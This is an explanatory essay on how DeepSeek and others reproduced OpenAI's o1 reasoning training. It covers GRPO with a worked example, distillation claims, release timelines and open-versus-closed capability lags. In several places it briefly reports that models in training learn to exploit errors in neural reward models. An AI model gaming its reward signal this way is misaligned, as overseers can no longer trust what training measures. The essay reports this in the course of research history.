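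The method was worth hiding because it greatly reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score. Almost a year later, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how much more computing power OpenAI would have needed to match o1's scores by training its predecessor, GPT-4o, in the old way. The estimate was about nine times as much on a test of graduate-level science questions, and the central estimate across several tests and model pairs was about ten times. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the computing power used. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because reasoning models also use more computing power on each answer. The tests also have answers that are easy to check, which is where the method works best.

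### The first attempts to copy o1

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes outside researchers' work from the day of o1's release to 8 October. The researchers knew that o1 existed and what OpenAI claimed for it, but they had no details of its implementation or training data and could not see its complete outputs. They said they weren't trying to match o1.

Qin and colleagues' main attempt combined a process reward model with a reasoning tree. A process reward model is a separate model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In a reasoning tree, the model tries several next steps, then several more after each of those, so that some branches end in right answers and others in wrong ones. The researchers turned this exploration, including dead ends and corrections, into long written examples and trained a model on them. With only 327 examples,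 the model scored about 8 percentage points higher on a set of competition mathematics problems than one trained on direct solutions. They believed this method was the most crucial part of o1's technology that they had decoded.

In December, Zeng and colleagues published a plan for reproducing o1. Like OpenAI, they put reinforcement learning at the centre, but they also assumed that o1's thinking was a form of search, like that of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players by examining a tree of possible moves. They recommended turning rewards for final answers into more detailed rewards for individual steps.

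These were sensible guesses. Hunter Lightman, one of the o1 researchers, had earlier led OpenAI's published work on marking each step, and Sequoia Capital, which interviewed him, described o1 as a merger of language models with AlphaGo-style learning. DeepSeek also tried both approaches. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reports that it gave up on step-by-step rewards because it is hard to define a step, hard to tell whether an unfinished argument is correct, and easy for the model being trained to exploit mistakes in the model that marks it. Tree search failed because a language model can continue a sentence in far more ways than a Go player has legal moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a model to judge reliably which branches were promising.

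OpenAI has never published its method, so outsiders can't be certain that these guesses about o1 were wrong. But DeepSeek matched most of o1's scores without using the guessed techniques.

Distillation was a shortcut. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (November 2024) claims in its subtitle to surpass o1-preview "through Simple Distillation" and asks whether that is big progress or a bitter lesson. The paper also proposes a 100-point checklist for how openly a team reports its replication. Zeng and colleagues pointed out that a distilled model is limited by the capability of the model it copies.

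### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained two models, and the simpler one, R1-Zero, best shows what the method needs. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learnt to predict text but had not been trained further to answer questions. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word).

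Developers usually train a base model on thousands of good human-written answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human examples would limit the ways of solving problems that the model could discover. The model's only instruction was a short template for writing its reasoning between one pair of markers and then its answer between another.

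Training then repeated a simple loop. The model wrote 16 answers to a question, a program checked each one, and the training algorithm made the better answers more likely. The program gave two kinds of reward, with equal weight:

* An accuracy reward for the right result. In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with a known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code on test cases.
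* A format reward for putting the reasoning between the correct markers.

DeepSeek didn't grade the reasoning itself when it trained R1. The dataset for reasoning tasks contained about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them. It also avoided using a second neural network to give the rewards, because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit such a network's mistakes.

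### The algorithm, with a worked example

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the standard term in reinforcement learning for the thing that chooses what to do, in this case the language model. GRPO adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) × Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's parameters, which training changes |
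| E | The average over the training questions and the sampled answers |
| G | The number of answers to each question (16 for R1-Zero) |
| Σᵢ | The sum over those answers, numbered i = 1 to G |
| ρᵢ | The probability that the model being updated gives answer i, divided by the probability that the old model, which wrote the answer, gave it |
| Aᵢ | The advantage: the reward for answer i minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation |
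| min | The smaller of two numbers |
| clip | A function that moves a number outside the range to the nearest end of it |
| ε | The width of that range, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model |
| Dᵢ | A penalty for moving away from a reference model. It equals x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for answer i divided by the current model's |
| β | The weight of the penalty (0.001 for R1-Zero) |

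Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model answers 12 with a probability of 25 per cent and 10 with a probability of 75 per cent. For one update, it writes four answers and gets one 12 and three 10s.

1. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433.
2. The advantage of the right answer is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73. The advantage of each wrong answer is (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.
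3. The model has not changed yet, so every ρ is 1. If the reference model is also the starting model, every D is 0.
4. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the logarithm of the odds of answering 12. It starts at ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75) = −1.10. Raising it by a small amount raises the logarithm of the probability of 12 by 0.75 times that amount, and lowers the logarithm of the probability of 10 by 0.25 times that amount.
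5. J therefore rises at a rate of (1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.58 × 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.43 for each unit increase in the parameter. With a step size of 1, the parameter becomes −1.10 + 0.43 = −0.67.
6. The probability of answering 12 is now about 34 per cent.

The ratio ρ for the right answer is now 0.34 ÷ 0.25 = 1.36. If ε were 0.2, the clip function would count it as 1.2, so making 12 even more likely based on the same four answers would not increase J. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, because a low limit removed the learning signal from many tokens. The penalty D for the right answer is about 0.04 and is multiplied by 0.001, so it hardly matters here. In practice, the software calculates the ratio separately for each token, as in the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The real step size was also much smaller,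 three millionths.

According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the reference model is typically the one that training started from. DeepSeek replaced it every 400 steps with the latest version of the model being trained, so that the model could move far from its starting point without changing too suddenly.

If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right, which may be one reason it works better on large models. DeepSeek's first experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, gave no meaningful improvement on its main mathematics test, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The gains came with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and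 671 billion parameters.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets the advantage from a second network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. That network is usually about as large as the language model, and the reward is especially hard to predict when the model may revise its reasoning later in the answer. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so it doesn't need the second network. DeepSeek found that PPO came close to GRPO's performance after careful tuning, so GRPO mainly saved money and memory.

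DeepSeek published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent, and on harder competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company also used GRPO for its V2 and V3 models. DeepSeek therefore already had a suitable algorithm when it learnt that o1 existed.

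Over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7 per cent. Its answers grew from short replies to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times more common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek quotes an answer from an intermediate version in which the algebra breaks off with the words "an aha moment I can flag here". These patterns resemble those Zeng and colleagues had found in OpenAI's samples, although DeepSeek had rewarded only right answers and the correct format.

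### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and following instructions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four further stages to fix these problems.

1. DeepSeek collected several thousand reasoning examples, mostly from R1-Zero itself. It kept those with correct answers, then used human annotators and V3 to rewrite them in a more natural, conversational style. It trained the base model on the results.
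2. It ran GRPO again with rule-based rewards and added a reward for language consistency, equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the model slightly worse at some tasks but easier to read.
3. The stage-2 model wrote several answers to each of a much larger set of questions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It combined about 600,000 of these with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and used all 800,000 to train the base model.
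4. It ran a second, broader stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. Rules still rewarded the reasoning tasks, and separate neural networks rewarded answers for being helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness networks only in the last 400 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, similarly explains that the stages come in this order because reasoning skills are fragile at first, and the less reliable rewards become usable only after the earlier stages have made those skills secure.

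After the first stage, the intermediate model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, but its AIME score was much lower, at 59.0 per cent. The score rose to 74.0 after the second stage and 78.1 after the third, and the final model scored 79.8. R1's largest gains over R1-Zero were in following instructions, writing and programming.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. It took o1's scores from official reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

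| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
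| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but clearly behind on factual questions and code editing. Training data can contain old test questions, so DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training. R1 answered an average of 11.3 of the 15 questions correctly, and o1 averaged 12.0. R1 therefore doesn't seem to have matched o1 by memorising the tests.

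The reasoning training was cheap, at $294,000 by DeepSeek's estimate. The estimate assumes a price of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H800 chips, with 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for the example data. It leaves out the training of V3-Base and the experiments with smaller models, so a newcomer would have had to spend far more.

### When the other models appeared

DeepSeek had already released a rival to o1 before R1. The table gives each model's public release date and the number of days since o1-preview was released.

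| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | A public preview, no paper |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 | Model weights, no full account of the training |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | An experimental product |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 130 | A paper on the method |
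| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | Model weights and a paper, which went onto a public archive on 22 January |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI's Grok 3 | 158 | A product |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | A product |

These dates are upper limits on how long each company needed, since it may have had a working model before it released one. DeepSeek certainly did. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled V3, released in December 2024, from an earlier version of R1 built on the older V2.5 model. DeepSeek had a working method at most 69 days after o1-preview, about half the four months between o1-preview and the R1 paper.

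Release dates also depend on business decisions. Anthropic came last in the table, but it offered reasoning as an optional mode of a general model, which may have taken longer to prepare than a preview. The models weren't equally good, so the table shows when each company released its first reasoning model, not when it caught up with OpenAI.

Kimi k1.5, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, is the most informative of the other cases. Moonshot described it on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train its model to write long chains of thought, without tree search, step-by-step rewards or a second network to predict the reward, though its training algorithm differed from DeepSeek's GRPO. Because the two companies reached the same simple design at the same time, they probably hadn't copied it from each other. But both had seen o1,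 so they weren't independent of OpenAI in the way that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were independent of Cocks.

### Rediscovery, imitation or distillation

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell which of DeepSeek's models it concerned or how much distillation had helped.

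The suspicion was reasonable, because distillation works very well. DeepSeek trained six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, and the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek gave a similar model large-scale reinforcement learning without distillation, it scored only 47.0 per cent, close to the 50.0 per cent of Alibaba's preview model. Anyone who could collect a stronger model's full reasoning would have been tempted to distil it.

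DeepSeek replied in the revised version of its paper, which *Nature* published after peer review in September 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include text written by OpenAI's models. It concedes that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learnt from those models indirectly. It adds that the data also contained a large amount of worked mathematics and code. R1-Zero's base model had therefore seen a great deal of reasoning, although R1-Zero was given no examples during its reasoning training.

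DeepSeek is unlikely to have copied o1's reasoning. V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview, so it can't have included answers from o1. OpenAI also hid o1's chains of thought from users, apart from a handful of published samples. DeepSeek says R1's reasoning examples came from its own models, mainly R1-Zero and its successor. The evidence against copying is weakest for R1's non-reasoning data, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3's later training. That data could have included answers from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek's statement about the base model doesn't cover that stage. Such answers might have improved R1's general responses but wouldn't explain the results of R1-Zero, which skipped that kind of training.

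To answer the objection, DeepSeek also ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, before any reasoning model had appeared. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for the ordinary instruction-trained version. This is good evidence that the method can improve reasoning in a model that has never seen o1's output, but weaker evidence about R1 itself, which is far larger and scored far higher.

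DeepSeek says that it did the experiments on this model "prior to the launch" of o1. This could mean that it ran them before September 2024, or only that Alibaba had released the model by then. If DeepSeek ran them before o1, it was already on its way to rediscovering the method without any hint from a product. But its stated purpose was to make sure the model had not seen reasoning data, which fits the second meaning better.

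Other groups soon tried the recipe. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues reported that a model with three billion parameters had learnt to check and revise its attempts at a number puzzle, for less than $30 in computing costs. A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported large gains for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 8,000 mathematics problems. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (May 2025) cites other open projects, including Logic-RL, DAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo. These small reproductions support DeepSeek's claim that rewarding right answers can teach a model to check and revise its work. They don't show that DeepSeek used nothing else, and none reached o1's level.

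Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote publicly in late January that DeepSeek's paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had little reason to concede this if it weren't true, although Chen could not have known everything DeepSeek had done.

R1 is best described as a rediscovery after a strong hint. DeepSeek imitated OpenAI's goal, used its own algorithm, and worked out the rest of the training method through experiments, several of which failed. Distillation may have improved the model slightly. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two methods in detail, so o1's training may have differed in important ways, with DeepSeek finding another method that achieved similar scores.

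### What the release gave away

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has passed on a claim, from an unnamed source he considers credible, that OpenAI did not realise how far ahead it was. According to this account, OpenAI's employees believed that other leading companies had already worked out similar methods, when those companies were substantially behind. OpenAI had held the improvements behind o1 for some time, and their release helped its rivals much more than it had expected. Greenblatt concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well until then, despite the press reports. The claim is second-hand and unconfirmed, and OpenAI's employees may have disagreed with one another about their rivals.

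If the account is true, it is unclear what rivals learnt in September 2024 that they had not already learnt from the rumours, since OpenAI still hadn't explained its method. Greenblatt gave two answers to this objection. He said the release revealed a few very helpful facts, which people learnt mainly by using the model rather than by reading the announcement. He also said rivals had little motivation to copy the work before then, because they didn't know how important it was or how good the results were. Others have argued that the few details OpenAI let slip were enough to rule out most alternative methods.

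The first replication papers are evidence that the clues did not point clearly to one method. Qin et al. and Zeng et al. had the announcement, the samples and access to o1-preview, but still built their plans around tree search and step-by-step rewards. DeepSeek tried the same approaches and failed, which suggests that it did not deduce the answer from o1 either. However, university groups had much less computing power than the companies, so they couldn't easily discover that a simple method works once the model is large enough.

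Motivation explains DeepSeek's case better. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024 and had already used right and wrong answers to improve a mathematics model. STaR, a method from 2022, had also trained models on their own reasoning whenever it led to a correct answer. It was still uncertain whether such training would help much on a very large model whose answers could grow to thousands of words. A company that doubted this would have tested the idea on a small model first, and DeepSeek's small models at first showed no improvement. After o1, that result was a reason to try a bigger model rather than stop.

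Even so, 69 days is a short time to learn of a result, abandon two wrong approaches, build the training system and launch a product. DeepSeek may have been working on the problem before September. If so, Greenblatt's source may have been right about the large American companies but wrong about at least one Chinese one, and OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek would have ended soon even without the release. The public evidence doesn't settle this, because nobody can observe what rivals would have done if OpenAI had not released o1.

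How long the method stayed secret also depends on when OpenAI first had it. If the Q* reports of November 2023 referred to an early version of the same method, OpenAI had it about ten months before releasing o1-preview, a year before DeepSeek released its first preview, and 14 months before a rival published a full recipe. Those 14 months are more than three times the four months counted from o1-preview's release, but far less than the 16 years that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret.

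## How quickly AI developers have matched one another, 2020 to 2026

The gap between OpenAI's reasoning work and DeepSeek's was 69 days to 14 months, depending on which dates we compare. Other researchers have measured similar gaps across many models, usually by how long one company's model took to match another's test scores, which doesn't show how long the company took to find the same methods.

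### Matching a score without finding the method

Suppose a company discovers a training method in January that improves a model as much as ten times the computing power would. It releases a model in October, and in December a rival releases one with the same score. The rival took two months to match the score. If it also found the method, it did so within 11 months of the first company. But it may have matched the score without finding the method, by using the old method with ten times as many chips or by training its model on answers from the first company's model.

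The first company also had the method for nine months before anyone outside saw a product. The length of that delay depends on safety tests and marketing as well as research. If the company had waited until the following January, the rival with more chips would have released its model first and seemed to be ahead, with no change in what either company knew.

### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It published the architecture and much of the training recipe but kept the weights private. Meta released OPT-175B, an open model of the same size, in May 2022, 23 months later by the dates in Epoch AI's table of models. Secrecy explains little of that delay, because Meta could read how GPT-3 worked. Training such a model was expensive, and few organisations had the chips and engineers to do it.

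The release dates also make the reproduction of GPT-3 look slower than it was. Google's laboratory DeepMind later reported that it had trained Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in November and December 2020, but it did not publish a paper about it until December 2021. A rival therefore had a comparable model about seven months after GPT-3, although outsiders going by publication dates would have counted 18 months.

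With AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, DeepMind was the developer others tried to match. In November 2020 it announced that the program had won a blind prediction contest by a wide margin, and it outlined the method without releasing a full description or code. A team at the University of Washington then built its own program, RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy without quite reaching it. The team described RoseTTAFold in June 2021, a month before DeepMind published its full method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites this as a case of a small academic team getting close to a frontier result within seven months, despite limited public information. The team knew that the problem was solvable and roughly how DeepMind had approached it, so this was a rediscovery after a hint, as with o1.

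GPT-4 stayed ahead for longer. On WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus significantly improved on GPT-4 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Meta's Llama 3 405B, which anyone could download, matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. OpenAI had finished training the model 218 days before releasing it, so it had GPT-4 for about 19 months before Claude 3 Opus appeared.

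OpenAI had stopped publishing its methods by then, but it had also used far more computing power to train its model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 26 times as many calculations as that of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released four months after GPT-4. Rivals could catch up by buying chips, by improving their methods or both. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 was scoring higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with about a sixth of the training computation, so methods had improved a great deal. We can't tell from this whether DeepSeek had found OpenAI's techniques or better ones of its own.

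### How far open models trail closed ones

Most recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai now make many of the leading open-weight models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher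 than the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

This test is generous, because an open model that scores lower than a closed one in 94 per cent of the resamples still counts as its equal. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

The choice of starting date also shortens the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5. But Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the open model would still have matched the best model available, so it would count from the release of Gemini 3 Pro and put the lag at about five months. Epoch AI's rule measures how out of date the best open model is. The eight-month figure is the relevant one for how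 long OpenAI had before an open model equalled GPT-5.

Epoch AI gives two other reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The previous edition, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind the index to estimate uncertainty better. Because the lag depends on how Epoch AI treats uncertainty, the next edition's estimate could differ even for the same models.

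In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August 2026 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that no fixed set of tests can measure several years of progress, because models eventually score near the maximum on each one. They divide the period into three eras and choose different tests for each. Within an era, they set the best result on each test to 100, scale the others to match, and average each model's results. They then measure how long open models took to reach the score of an early closed model of that era.

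| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (models that carry out long tasks with tools) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

In the earliest era, no open model overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The fall from 17 months to 8.5 fits, but another halving would give 4.25 months, and both agentic figures are longer. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend, and the researchers chose the eras' boundaries and tests by judgement.

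How long DeepSeek took to match o1-preview depends heavily on the tests used. On their combined score, the original R1 was still 12.1 points behind in January 2025, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with the May update. That lag is roughly twice the four months implied by DeepSeek's own published scores, which showed R1 level with even the full o1 in mathematics by January.

Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that safety testing now delays closed models more than open ones, which would make rivals seem quicker than they are. They reply that such delays are not new. If Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Claude Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable, about half as long as OpenAI waited with GPT-4. This comparison weakens the objection to the trend, but estimating how long a company had a capability to itself still requires adding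 the time it held the model before release to the lag between public releases.

### Cyber skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, so developers have less chance to tune their models to the tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer simulated attacks. A technically literate beginner could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

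GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind. In the simulation described at greatest length, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of cyber skill.

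AISI's overall estimate of the gap is therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The estimate roughly agrees with AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months.

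A lag like this measures the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched, not how soon open models will match the newest closed ones. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. No open model had matched them by July, and AISI warned that its figures do not predict when one will. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. The two institutes' findings are consistent, because an open model can be only four months out of date and still much less capable if closed models improved quickly in those months.

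The same thing happens on general tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates lags from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several difficult tests. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months before it, but the best closed model scored 60.

Later estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the index. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. That test used only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, but developers have had little reason to train for it.

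| Source | Tests | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many, combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Many, combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | Several, combined | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
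| Epoch AI | Cyber, combined | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest lags come from averages of well-known tests, which developers can train for. The two cyber estimates for 2026 overlap at the top of AISI's range, so they don't show whether the gap widened again after the summer.

### Rival frontier developers

The largest closed developers are much closer to one another. In July 2025, two of them tested models on new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school mathematicians. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The olympiad's markers graded DeepMind's answers, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

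The two-day difference shows that neither company had a large lead on this kind of problem by that summer. It doesn't measure how far apart their research was, because the contest date determined when both could have a result, and one of them might have had its method for months. Both companies had been selling reasoning models for at least seven months, so their methods had a common starting point.

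Successive releases from leading developers also score close together on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 in December. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 156.6 two weeks later. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the index can't reliably rank these models. Another developer now often matches a leading developer's score within weeks.

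### How much computing power explains

Companies may draw level because they discover the same methods, or because they all buy more chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They estimated the computing power used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. They then fitted this equation:

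ln( yᵢ ÷ (1 − yᵢ) ) = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yᵢ | The score of model i, as a fraction between 0 and 1 |
| cᵢ | The computing power used to train it |
| β₀ | A constant |
| β₁ | The effect of ten times as much computing power |
| δₜ | The effect of the release period, which captures methods that spread to everyone |
| νⱼ | The effect of the developer, the "secret sauce" |
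| εᵢ | Whatever is left over for that particular model |

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Mertens and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.789. A model that scores 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, so ten times as much computing power would raise its log-odds to 0.789, which is a score of about 69 per cent.

Dividing any other effect by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of computing power. The effect for the latest period, compared with the earliest, is 0.692, and 10 to the power 0.692 ÷ 0.789 is about 7.5. Shared progress between early 2023 and early 2025 was therefore equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much computing power. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which means its training is about 60 times as efficient as that of small developers. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, which means its training is 2.3 times as efficient as theirs.

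Mertens and colleagues conclude that developer-specific efficiency is real and accounts for 14 to 18 per cent of the differences in scores. However, their definition of secret sauce includes good datasets, engineering skill and the use of a stronger model as a teacher, so a company that distilled a rival's model would appear to have a secret of its own. The estimates are also least certain for the companies most likely to have valuable secrets. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all positive, but none is much larger than its margin of error, because the sample has few of their models. Efficiency can also vary widely between models from the same company. After allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its computing power 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

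Their other main finding is that computing power explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Training computation grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model in their earliest period, to GPT-4.5, the best in their latest, and the log-odds rose by 2.5. They estimate that extra computing power alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and secret sauce 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

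That comparison starts from a weak model, Llama 2 70B. OpenAI released the far stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, well inside the earliest period. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, training computation at the frontier grew about 190-fold by GPT-4.5, not 5,000-fold. The effect of computing power also seems smaller for big models. When Mertens and colleagues considered only the larger models of major developers, β₁ fell to 0.467, and at that rate even a 5,000-fold increase would add only about 1.7. Computing power probably still mattered most, but it may explain much less than 80 to 90 per cent.

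The study's main results also exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data doesn't record the computing power they use to answer questions. When Mertens and colleagues added these models, computing power explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest cause. The main results therefore mostly leave out the method behind reasoning models, which was the most valuable secret of the period.

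Methods matter much more to a company trying to match a rival's older model cheaply than to one trying to lead. Among major developers, the computing power needed to score 15 per cent on the test fell 50-fold, and secret methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the drop.

### Companies with less computing power, and distillation

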